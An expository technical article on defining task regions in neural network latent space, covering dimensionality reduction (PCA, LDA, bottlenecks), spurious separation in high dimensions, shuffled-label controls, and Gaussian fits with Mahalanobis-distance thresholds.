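# Task Regions in Neural Network Latent Space: Low-Dimensional Coordinates and Mahalanobis-Distance Thresholds

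## What is a task region in a neural network?

A task region is the part of a neural network's internal space where the inputs of one task tend to fall. A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Inputs from the same task often produce similar lists. When they do, someone with access to the network can record a layer's list for many examples of the task, treat each list as a point in space, and draw a boundary around the points. A new input is in the region if its point falls inside the boundary.

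The boundary here is an ellipsoid, the version of an ellipse in higher dimensions. Drawing it takes several steps, each requiring a choice that can change the result.

### From an input to a latent code

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer then revises every token's list, using the lists of the tokens before it. The list a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state. Because these models work from left to right, a hidden state contains no information about later tokens, and only the last token's state can draw on the whole text.

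Mistral-7B, an open language model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. A text of 256 tokens therefore yields more than 33 million numbers, about a million of them per layer. To compare texts of different lengths, a researcher needs a single list of fixed length for each text, called its latent code. One common choice is the last token's hidden state at some chosen layer. Another is the average over all $T$ tokens,

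$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t ,$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$. When a computer processes several texts at once, it pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, and these have to stay out of the average. *UCS* (2026), a method for choosing the worked examples in a prompt, multiplies each hidden state by 1 if its token is real and by 0 if it is filler, then divides the sum by the number of real tokens.

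The benefit of averaging seems to depend on where the tokens come from. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, had the language model Qwen3-14B write 128 tokens about each of 1,024 image captions. They checked whether captions of similar images received similar latent codes. Averaging over the generated tokens gave better agreement with the images than any single token did. Averaging over the prompt tokens did no better than the best single tokens near the prompt's end, and agreement was much weaker overall, at 0.184 compared with 0.410 for the generated text, out of a maximum of 1.

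Averaging greatly lowered agreement with emotion labels in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026). The study grouped the latent codes of short texts from a small Llama model and compared the groups with 28 emotion labels, using a score that is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The score was .171 with the hidden state at the final position and about .04 with either of two averages.

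*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of how this can happen. Suppose that every ordinary text has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every odd text has one near (−1, 1) and another near (1, −1). No token of an odd text lies close to a token of an ordinary one, but the tokens in each text average to roughly (0, 0), so the latent code does not distinguish odd texts from ordinary ones.

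The width of the hidden states, which designers fix before training, determines the length of the code. The width was 512 in the original 2017 transformer and is in the thousands in models like Mistral-7B. One explanation for why width helps is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, each as a direction in the space. Researchers call this superposition. Directions that are not perpendicular interfere with one another. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the typical overlap between them shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Ignoring constants, the overlap is 1/8 for a width of 64 and 1/64 for a width of 4,096.

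### What counts as a task

A task here is a kind of work for which someone has a set of examples, such as answering general instructions or writing code. For an image classifier, the tasks may be groups of classes. A network that first learns to name ten animals and later ten vehicles has two tasks, even though both are image classification. The researcher decides how finely to divide the work into tasks.

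The running example comes from *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (Chaudhry, 2026), which used Mistral-7B with its original weights frozen. One task, the instruction prompts, consists of 4,000 texts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with responses that covers summarization, question answering, creative writing and factual recall. The other, the code prompts, consists of 4,000 texts from CodeAlpaca, where the instructions ask for code in Python, JavaScript, SQL and other languages. Each prompt is described by 64 numbers. A request for code is also an instruction, so in practice the two tasks are separated by which collection a text came from. A region fitted to one task will therefore reflect whatever distinguishes the collections, including differences in format and length that have little to do with the task itself.

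Subject matter causes a similar problem. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, first clustered the codes from a text encoder to sort user prompts by type of task. This worked poorly because the longer the prompt, the more its code reflected its subject and the less it reflected what the user wanted done. A request to fix a mortgage calculator could land nearer to an essay question on mortgages than to another debugging request. The remedy was to have a language model write a short definition of each task, such as "debug code", and append the definition's code to the prompt's code.

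A task's region is therefore where a particular set of examples falls, given a layer, a way of combining tokens and a way of reducing the dimensions of the result. The network itself contains no boundary around the region. The regions for two tasks may overlap, and a point may lie in neither.

### The procedure in five steps

1. Collect codes. Run examples of the task through the network and store one latent code for each. The instruction prompts give a table of 4,000 rows and 4,096 columns, since Chaudhry averages the final layer's hidden states over the tokens of each text.

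2. Reduce dimensions. Replace each latent code with a shorter list, its latent coordinates. Here 4,096 numbers become 64, each between −1 and 1. Chaudhry trains a small network to do this alongside the rest of the system; many other researchers use a fixed statistical recipe such as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the points vary most.

3. Fit a Gaussian. Describe the cloud of points by its mean, which is 64 numbers, and its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For 64 coordinates the matrix has 2,080 distinct entries. For the original 4,096 it would have over eight million, far more than 4,000 examples can pin down.

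4. Set a percentile threshold. Compute each example's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the mean in units of the cloud's own spread in each direction, and find the value that 95 percent of the examples do not exceed. By construction about 3,800 of the 4,000 instruction prompts lie within it and about 200 lie beyond. Chaudhry takes the threshold from the same points that shaped the Gaussian. A more cautious analyst would keep some examples out of the fit and use only those, a calibration set, to choose the threshold.

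5. Test new points. Put a new input through the same network and the same reduction, compute its distance from the stored mean, and compare that with the threshold. A larger distance makes the input out-of-region.

Mahalanobis distance is much older than its use for task regions. In *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta* (1931), Mahalanobis describes developing it while comparing body measurements of Anglo-Indians with those of Indian castes, after finding that Karl Pearson's existing coefficient depended too heavily on sample size. The usual citation is his *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). The common story that he was comparing skulls is not quite accurate, since the Anglo-Indian measurements came from living people.

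In the fifth step of the running example, Chaudhry ran 400 held-out texts of each kind through the system and found the code prompts well outside the instruction region. A t-SNE plot, which arranges many-dimensional points on a flat page, showed two clean clusters. But training had penalized code prompts that fell inside or too near the instruction region. This penalty caused at least part of the gap, and the same two sets of prompts might sit closer together in a network trained without it.

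### Looking, choosing and flagging

People draw such regions for different reasons, and evidence that is good enough for one purpose may be nearly worthless for another.

Some researchers only want to look at what a model does internally. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a model's activations at one of ten positions in a prompt, then recorded the hidden state at the prompt's last token. They did this for 100 concepts, averaged over 30 repetitions, and plotted the resulting 1,000 points for each layer along their three leading principal components. The points for the ten positions largely overlapped just below one particular layer, then abruptly formed ten separate clusters at that layer. The researchers also ran k-means, an algorithm that groups points without using their labels, and counted how often its groups matched the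 true positions. One layer below the change, the match was already better than chance, so there was some weaker structure that the plot didn't show. For this use, a region doesn't need an exact boundary, but it must exist in the measured coordinates as well as in the plot. A better-than-chance k-means match is reasonable evidence that it does.

Others want to choose which component, often an adapter, should handle an input. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights that gives a frozen network a new skill. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer computes $(W + BA)x$ instead of $Wx$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this adds about 65,000 numbers to the original's nearly 17 million. Adapters are small enough that people publish them in bulk. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues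 (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, counted over 2,300 for a single version of Llama 2.

Their own method for choosing among adapters does not use ellipsoids. It represents each task by the average code of a few sample queries, using a separate text encoder, and ranks the tasks by how closely their averages point in the same direction as the code of a new query. It then blends the outputs of the best matches' adapters. On 48 tasks, each with its own adapter, the method reached 101.2 percent of the performance of an oracle that always uses the adapter trained for the query's task. The figure can exceed 100 because a blend can outperform that single adapter. The test measures the quality of the answers, so some confusion between neighbouring tasks does no harm if their adapters do equally well on the query. The ranking also always produces a best match,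 however poor, so success at choosing is little evidence of whether the system would detect a query that belongs to none of its tasks.

Chaudhry's system also makes a choice, using the 64 coordinates to select which 8 of 16 small adapters act in each layer. The region records which coordinates later training should not disturb.

Methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs distinguish in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the reference data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source. More formally, Hofmann and colleagues call an input OOD when its probability under the reference source falls below a small chosen value. They give the example of a model trained to summarize news that receives a cooking recipe. Being outside a task region is different from being OOD. A code prompt lies outside the instruction region even though Mistral-7B has processed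 plenty of code, and an input from an entirely new source may land inside it.

Two metrics commonly describe how well a distance separates insiders from outsiders. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen outsider scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen insider. Random guessing gives 50 percent. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95 percent) is the share of outsiders accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of insiders, so lower is better.

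AUROC and FPR95 both depend heavily on which outside texts are used for testing. Hofmann and colleagues took a summarization model trained on BBC articles, averaged its token vectors, fitted a Gaussian and scored new texts by Mahalanobis distance, which is nearly the five-step procedure without the dimensionality reduction. Against chat dialogues, the AUROC was 99.77 percent and the FPR95 was 0.17 percent. Against articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC fell to 68.95 percent and the FPR95 rose to 92.16 percent, which means that a threshold set to admit 95 percent of the BBC articles would also have admitted 92 percent of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Averaging the token vectors may partly explain the weaker result. The group's own method, which replaces the plain average with learned weights on the tokens, lowered the FPR95 for these articles to 12.88 percent.

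*VLA-FAIL* (2026) monitors robot-control models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. Instead of averaging, it computes a separate squared Mahalanobis distance from the training data for each token position in the last layer and keeps the largest, so one unusual token is enough to raise the score. The aim is to catch failures, but a robot may fail in a familiar scene or succeed in an unfamiliar one. A good AUROC on unfamiliar scenes is therefore only indirect evidence that the monitor works. Operators need to know how often it raises the alarm when the robot is going to fail, and how often it does so when the robot is not.

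## How are thousands of activations reduced to a few coordinates, and what is lost?

There are three common ways to do the second step of the procedure, reducing a latent code to a few latent coordinates. PCA uses only the variation among the codes and ignores their task labels, so it can discard a real difference between tasks. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the tasks. A learned bottleneck is a narrow layer whose weights come from training. Any method that uses labels can make tasks look different when they are not.

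### Principal component analysis

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the latent codes of $n$ prompts and $\mu$ their mean. PCA starts from the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top .$$

The eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the codes along $v_j$. The analyst sorts them from largest to smallest variance, puts the first $k$ side by side in a matrix $V_k$, and computes the coordinates

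$$z = V_k^\top (x-\mu).$$

The share of variance explained is $(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k)$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

This calculation doesn't use task labels, so it keeps a direction along which two tasks differ only if the variance along that direction is large. Suppose that two tasks have equally many points in a plane. On axis 1, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. On axis 2, both have a variance of 0.1, but their means are +1 and −1. The pooled variance on axis 2 is 1.1, with 0.1 from the scatter within each task and 1 from the gap between the means. The first principal component is therefore axis 1, with 100/101.1, or 98.9 percent, of the variance. If only that coordinate is kept, the two tasks overlap completely. On the discarded axis, the means are 2 apart and each task's standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1}$, about 0.32, so the tasks are 6.3 standard deviations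 apart. A cut at zero on that axis would put fewer than one point in a thousand on the wrong side.

Rescaling both axes to equal variance would remove axis 1's advantage, but that helps here only because the separating direction is one of the axes. In a hidden state, the difference between two tasks may be spread over hundreds of the 4,096 numbers, and rescaling each number separately will not isolate it.

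Something similar happens in trained networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer two unrelated questions about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new strings. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy answer nevertheless accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5 percent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each easy answer, with the hard answers mixed together in both. When the researchers kept only two components, the network still answered the easy question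 perfectly. It did no better than chance on the hard question until they kept at least four. Training on more easy questions pushed the hard one into still later components.

### What variance explained says about a task

If the variance explained is 90 percent, the average squared distance between two codes is 90 percent of what it was before the reduction. This measure is useful for judging the overall shape of the cloud, but not for judging whether any one difference within it survives. If the gap between task means accounts for more variance than the reduction discarded, some of the gap must survive; if not, all of it may be lost. In the worked example, the gap accounts for 1/101.1 of the variance, just under 1 percent, and the reduction discarded 1.1 percent, so the whole gap could have been lost.

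In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) gave six language models 200 prompts for each of six word tasks, such as finding antonyms or capital cities. Thirty principal components accounted for 40 to 90 percent of the variance, depending on the model and task. As the researchers point out, this does not show that the models use those components to find the answers, so they needed a separate test for that.

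A direction that holds little of the variance can still be relevant. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a single direction in the hidden states, to separate true statements from false ones. At layer 25 of a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, the direction for one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" held 1.01 percent of the variance, and right and wrong sums separated when plotted along it. The direction for statements that required counting among five cities held 1.12 percent, but true and false statements were almost indistinguishable along it.

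How well two groups can be separated depends on the size of the gap between them relative to the scatter in the same direction. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, proves a version of this for periodic patterns. Two sets of embeddings can contain a pattern of equal total strength and still give very different probe accuracies, because accuracy also depends on whether the noise lies in the same directions as the pattern.

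Many analysts choose the number of components by how much variance they explain. *PRISM* (2026), which models the steps of a language model's reasoning, keeps 128 because the curve of explained variance flattens around there. A better way is to check how much of the relevant information the components retain. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) did this with sequences generated by a process with a hidden state. It used a linear probe to predict an ideal observer's estimate of that state from the first $k$ components of a language model's activations. Accuracy levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 components, with more needed when the state was harder to infer.

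The components also depend on the inputs used to find them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match nested brackets, then reduced the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a layer uses. With only four dimensions left, the models made nearly the same predictions as before on familiar bracket patterns, but often gave different answers on new patterns, where the original models were still almost perfect. Similarly, components fitted to instruction and code prompts may leave out whatever distinguishes a third task.

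### Linear discriminant analysis

LDA compares two kinds of spread. For tasks $k = 1, \dots, K$ with $n_k$ codes each and means $\mu_k$, the within-task and between-task scatter matrices are

$$S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad S_B = \sum_k n_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top .$$

LDA looks for the direction $w$ that maximizes the ratio of between-task to within-task spread,

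$$J(w) = \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}.$$

For two tasks, LDA gives the direction $w \propto S_W^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$. In the worked example, the difference between the means is (0, 2) and the within-task variances are 100 and 0.1. Dividing each difference by its variance gives (0, 20), which points along axis 2, the axis that PCA discarded. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that LDA returns the line between the two means if the scatter is the same in every direction and for both tasks.

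LDA gives at most $K-1$ coordinates, because the $K$ task means differ along at most $K-1$ dimensions. Two tasks therefore give a single coordinate, and 64 coordinates require at least 65 tasks. A bigger difficulty is that the formula requires the inverse of $S_W$. With 200 codes in 4,096 dimensions, $S_W$ has no inverse, because the within-task spread is exactly zero along some directions.

### Separation that any labels would produce

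Take 200 prompts and give each a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Write the codes as the rows of a matrix $X$ with 200 rows and 4,096 columns. Unless some code is an exact combination of others, the equation

$$Xw = y$$

has a solution, since it amounts to 200 independent conditions on 4,096 unknowns. Along the direction $w$, every prompt labelled +1 lands on exactly +1 and every other prompt on exactly −1. Someone looking at the cloud from that angle would see two perfectly tight, well-separated groups, even though the labels are meaningless.

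In *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models*, Kim, Ahn and Jung (2022) call this data piling and note that it happens with any data when there are more dimensions than points. New points from the same source generally do not pile up this way.

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 covers the case where points outnumber dimensions. It assumes general position, which means that in $d$ dimensions no set of $d$ or fewer points is linearly dependent. In the form given by Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, the number of ways to label $N$ such points so that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups is

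$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The proof adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so

$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

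Four points in a plane, for example, have 16 labellings, and a line through the origin can separate 8 of them. In general, every labelling of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions is separable when $N \le d$, and exactly half are when $N = 2d$. In high dimensions, the separable share falls steeply from nearly all to nearly none around $N = 2d$.

For 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, all $2^{200}$ labellings are separable. For the 8,000 prompts of the running example, the formula gives about 98 percent, and even with 8,192 prompts half of all labellings would be separable. A flat boundary in the full space that perfectly separated the instruction prompts from the code prompts it was fitted to would therefore be almost worthless as evidence. In 64 dimensions, a random labelling of even 200 prompts has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being separable, provided that the reduction to 64 did not use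 the labels.

Real codes often lie close to a subspace of much lower dimension. If they lie exactly within it, its dimension replaces $d$ in the formula, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes. But a little scatter around the subspace is enough to restore general position, so the formula still uses the full $d$. The separating direction then depends on that scatter, which will be different for the next batch of prompts.

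### Held-out prompts and shuffled labels

If labels are assigned by coin toss, a new prompt's code contains no information about its label, and any rule will be right about half the time. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* (Ruiz-Perez et al., 2020) shows this for PLS-DA, a relative of LDA that looks for directions with high covariance with the labels. The researchers gave random points random labels and raised the ratio of dimensions to points from 1:2 to 200:1. The two groups looked further apart as the ratio rose, but when the researchers repeatedly fitted the method to part of the data and tested it on the rest, its error rates were 53, 53, 50 and 48 percent.

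The projection, like the final classifier, has to be fitted without the test prompts. If an analyst computes an LDA axis from all 200 prompts and only then sets 50 aside, those 50 have already influenced the axis and will look separated on it. A stricter test sets aside whole sources of data. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026), a biology study, fitted LDA to cells from 16 donors and applied it to cells from 15 others. For prompts, the equivalent would be testing on a different collection of code requests.

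A shuffled-label test measures how well the whole procedure does when the labels have no real relation to the activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly permuted the training labels, left the hidden states and test labels unchanged, and retrained the probe. Held-out accuracy should then fall to chance. Accuracy on the training prompts may well stay at 100 percent, which would show that high training accuracy with the real labels is little evidence of a real pattern.

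In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models reached 69 to 91 percent accuracy on a three-way task. With shuffled labels, they averaged 33 percent, the same as guessing.

Searching for the best layer makes chance results look better. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 48.8 percent, but the best layer of one model reached 62.2 percent. The real labels gave 71 to 77 percent, which is still higher, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 50 percent would suggest. An analyst who wants to use the best layer should either choose it on separate data or repeat the search after each shuffle.

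A single shuffle of the labels is also not enough when the sample is small. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports an AUROC of 67.0 percent for distinguishing two forms of dementia from brain recordings. Over 100 shuffles, the AUROC averaged 51.7 percent with a standard deviation of 10.6. The reported p-value of 0.099 implies that nine of the shuffles did at least as well as the real labels.

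Neither check identifies what separates the groups. If code prompts are longer than instruction prompts, length will separate held-out prompts too, and shuffling will destroy that separation as it would any other. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* therefore adds a baseline that uses short character sequences from the text instead of hidden states. Such a baseline would probably separate Alpaca from CodeAlpaca very well, since many of the code prompts name a programming language. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) instead controls for length in a set of 400 reasoning and factual-recall prompts. The two kinds still occupy different parts of a plot of the first two principal components, though the study does not treat the plot as sufficient evidence by itself.

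### Learned bottlenecks

A bottleneck replaces the fixed recipe with a trained function. One simple form is

$$z = \tanh\!\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, tanh squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1, and training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The result depends on the training objective. If the objective is to reconstruct $x$ from $z$, the bottleneck is a curved version of PCA and can lose small differences for the same reason. If the objective uses task labels, as Chaudhry's penalty on misplaced code prompts does, it can produce separation as LDA can, and because it can bend the space, it has more ways of doing so.

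More data will not cure a poorly chosen objective. *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2026) trained a small bottleneck on 20,000 artificial examples so that each class would form a Gaussian cloud in the coordinates, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The training maximized the likelihood of the data, which for each example contains the terms

$$-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k) - \tfrac12 \log|\Sigma| .$$

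The second term grows without limit as the determinant $|\Sigma|$ approaches zero, so training could keep improving the score by shrinking every class toward its mean. The determinant fell to about $3\times10^{-10}$, and two of the classes merged into one. Coordinates like these are a poor basis for a Mahalanobis distance because, with so little spread, a trivial change in an input can produce a very large distance from the task.

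Analysts can also combine methods. *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for tree structures in language models, first applies PCA, then learns a projection to five dimensions, and keeps half of the responses for testing.

### Choices made before the reduction

A projection can only keep information that is in the latent code, and that depends first on the layer. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, while arithmetic statements became separable much later. But between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked true and false statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near zero. Testing the probe only on held-out statements of the original kind would not have revealed this problem.

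The token position and the wording around it also matter. Poulis and colleagues used the final token and found that putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular to those found without the added text. Ending with a period instead of a colon made little difference, but dropping the "Answer" cue brought the directions close to the originals again. Lee and Vijayan found that question words, separators and answer words formed separate clusters in the components they examined. If one task's codes come from punctuation and another's from words, the coordinates may separate the tasks for that reason alone.

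Averaging over tokens is already a linear reduction. If a difference cancels out in the average, as in the toy example by Hofmann and colleagues, no later projection can recover it. Averaging also changes the spread of the codes. If tokens varied independently, the variance of their average would be inversely proportional to their number, so codes for 10-token prompts would have ten times the variance of codes for 100-token prompts. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect is weaker, but prompt length can still change how widely a task's codes spread.

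*DecodeShare* (2026) subtracts each task's own mean before running PCA on the pooled states, which makes sense because it looks for directions that the tasks share. For task regions, this step would remove the differences between task means that help tell the tasks apart. It also couldn't be applied to a new input, whose task is unknown. Subtracting one overall mean avoids both problems.

### What to report

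Anyone who publishes latent coordinates should state whether the reduction used labels, how many dimensions it kept, and whether any fitted step, including the choice of layer, used the test points. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a clean gap is a real finding or would have appeared with any 200 prompts.

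## How do a Gaussian fit and a Mahalanobis distance define a region?

Once every example of a task has latent coordinates, a Gaussian fit and a distance threshold are enough to define the task's region. In the running example, storing the mean, covariance matrix and threshold takes only 2,145 numbers.

### The mean, the covariance matrix and the distance

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the latent coordinates of $n$ examples of one task, each a list of $k$ numbers. The sample mean and the sample covariance matrix are

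$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-m)(z_i-m)^\top .$$

Each diagonal entry of $S$ is the variance of one coordinate. An off-diagonal entry is positive if two coordinates tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. PCA starts from a matrix of the same form, but that matrix is usually computed from all the tasks pooled, while $S$ is computed from a single task.

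The Mahalanobis distance of a point $z$ from the task is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top S^{-1}(z-m)} .$$

With one coordinate, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the point and the mean. With several uncorrelated coordinates, it is the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers. The inverse matrix $S^{-1}$ also accounts for correlations between coordinates. It exists only if the examples vary in every direction, which takes at least $k+1$ of them, and estimating it reliably takes many more.

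The link to a Gaussian is its density,

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-k/2}\,|S|^{-1/2}\, e^{-d(z)^2/2} .$$

For a given task, only $d$ changes from point to point, so points at the same distance have the same density and together form the surface of an ellipsoid. *Elliptical Insights* (2013), a survey of the geometry behind statistical methods, traces the two-dimensional version to Francis Galton's work on ellipses and dates the extension to many dimensions 20 to 30 years later.

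The factor $|S|^{-1/2}$ matters when an analyst compares two tasks, because the task with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is not always the most probable one. Suppose both tasks have a mean of 0 on a single coordinate, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A point at 1 has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 from the narrow task and 0.1 from the broad one, but its density is about six times higher under the narrow task.

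### Ordinary distance after whitening

Whitening is a change of coordinates that gives the cloud a variance of 1 in every direction. It starts from the eigenvectors of $S$, which point along the axes of the ellipsoid. Put them side by side in a matrix $V$, and put the variances along them, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$, on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, so that $S = V\Lambda V^\top$. Then subtract the mean, rotate the cloud so that its axes line up with the coordinate axes, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation:

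$$y = \Lambda^{-1/2}\, V^\top (z-m) .$$

The covariance matrix of the new coordinates is

$$\Lambda^{-1/2} V^\top S\, V \Lambda^{-1/2} = \Lambda^{-1/2}\Lambda\,\Lambda^{-1/2} = I ,$$

so they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Since $S^{-1} = V\Lambda^{-1}V^\top$, the squared length of $y$ is

$$\|y\|^2 = (z-m)^\top V \Lambda^{-1} V^\top (z-m) = (z-m)^\top S^{-1}(z-m) = d(z)^2 .$$

The Mahalanobis distance is therefore the ordinary distance from the origin after whitening, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball. Rotating the whitened cloud would change the points' coordinates but not their distances from the origin.

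Written out direction by direction, where $v_j$ is the $j$-th eigenvector, the result is

$$d(z)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\big(v_j^\top(z-m)\big)^2}{\lambda_j} .$$

Moving away from the mean adds more to the squared Mahalanobis distance in directions where the task varies less. A move of 0.5 adds 0.25 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but 25 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1.

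The distance does not depend on the units of the coordinates. If an analyst multiplies one coordinate by a thousand, or replaces the coordinates with an invertible linear mixture of them, and then refits $m$ and $S$, every distance stays the same. PCA does depend on units, so rescaling the data before PCA can still affect which coordinates the analyst keeps.

### A worked example in two dimensions

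Take a task with a mean of zero and the covariance matrix

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \frac{1}{7}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 2, and they tend to rise and fall together. The cloud is long in the direction (1, 1), where the variance is 7, and narrow in the direction (1, −1), where the variance is 1.

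The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both lie 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$d(2,2)^2 = \tfrac{1}{7}(16 - 24 + 16) = \tfrac{8}{7}, \qquad d(2,-2)^2 = \tfrac{1}{7}(16 + 24 + 16) = 8 ,$$

so the distances are 1.07 and 2.83. Whitening gives the same answer, because it divides the first point's 2.83 by $\sqrt{7}$ and the second point's by 1. If the cloud is Gaussian, 95 percent of its points lie within a distance of 2.45. The region therefore admits (2, 2) and excludes (2, −2).

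Each coordinate of (2, −2) is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the combination is unusual because this task's coordinates rarely have opposite signs at that size. Separate limits on each coordinate would not exclude this point.

Papers differ on whether they report $d$ or $d^2$, and the term "Mahalanobis distance" can mean either. Chaudhry uses $d$, while *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar medical images, uses the term for $d^2$. Squaring does not change the order of the points, so it does not affect AUROC or a percentile threshold computed from the same quantity. But combining a threshold from one paper with a formula from another can cause errors. In the example, the point (2, −2) has $d = 2.83$, and comparing this with the squared threshold of 5.99 would wrongly admit it. Squaring also affects any score that adds the distance to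 something else, because it gives large distances more weight.

### The chi-square law

The 2.45 comes from the distribution of squared distances. Suppose that the task's coordinates really are Gaussian and that $m$ and $S$ are exact. The whitened coordinates are then independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and

$$d^2 = y_1^2 + y_2^2 + \dots + y_k^2 .$$

Such a sum has a chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. Each term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so $d^2$ has a mean of $k$ and a variance of $2k$.

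For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of points within Mahalanobis distance $r$ of the mean is $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$. Setting this share to 0.95 gives $r = \sqrt{-2\ln 0.05} \approx 2.45$. By the same formula, about 56 percent of the task's points have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2), and just under 2 percent have a larger one than (2, −2).

In 64 dimensions, the squared distance averages 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. A typical point is therefore about 8 from the mean, and the boundary that contains 95 percent of points is at a distance of $\sqrt{83.7}$, or about 9.15. Nine in ten points lie between 6.8 and 9.15. About three in a million lie within 5 of the mean, whereas in two dimensions 39 percent lie within 1.

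This may seem odd, because the density of a Gaussian is highest at its center. But there is very little room near the center of a high-dimensional space. The volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{k-1}$, so the share of points near that distance is proportional to

$$r^{k-1} e^{-r^2/2} ,$$

which peaks at $r = \sqrt{k-1}$. The peak is at 1 in two dimensions and at 7.9 in 64. The task's points form a fairly thin shell around the mean, and hardly any example of the task resembles the average example.

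A region with only an upper limit on distance includes an input that lands exactly on the mean, at a distance of 0, even though a Gaussian task would practically never produce such an input. An analyst could add a lower limit to exclude them.

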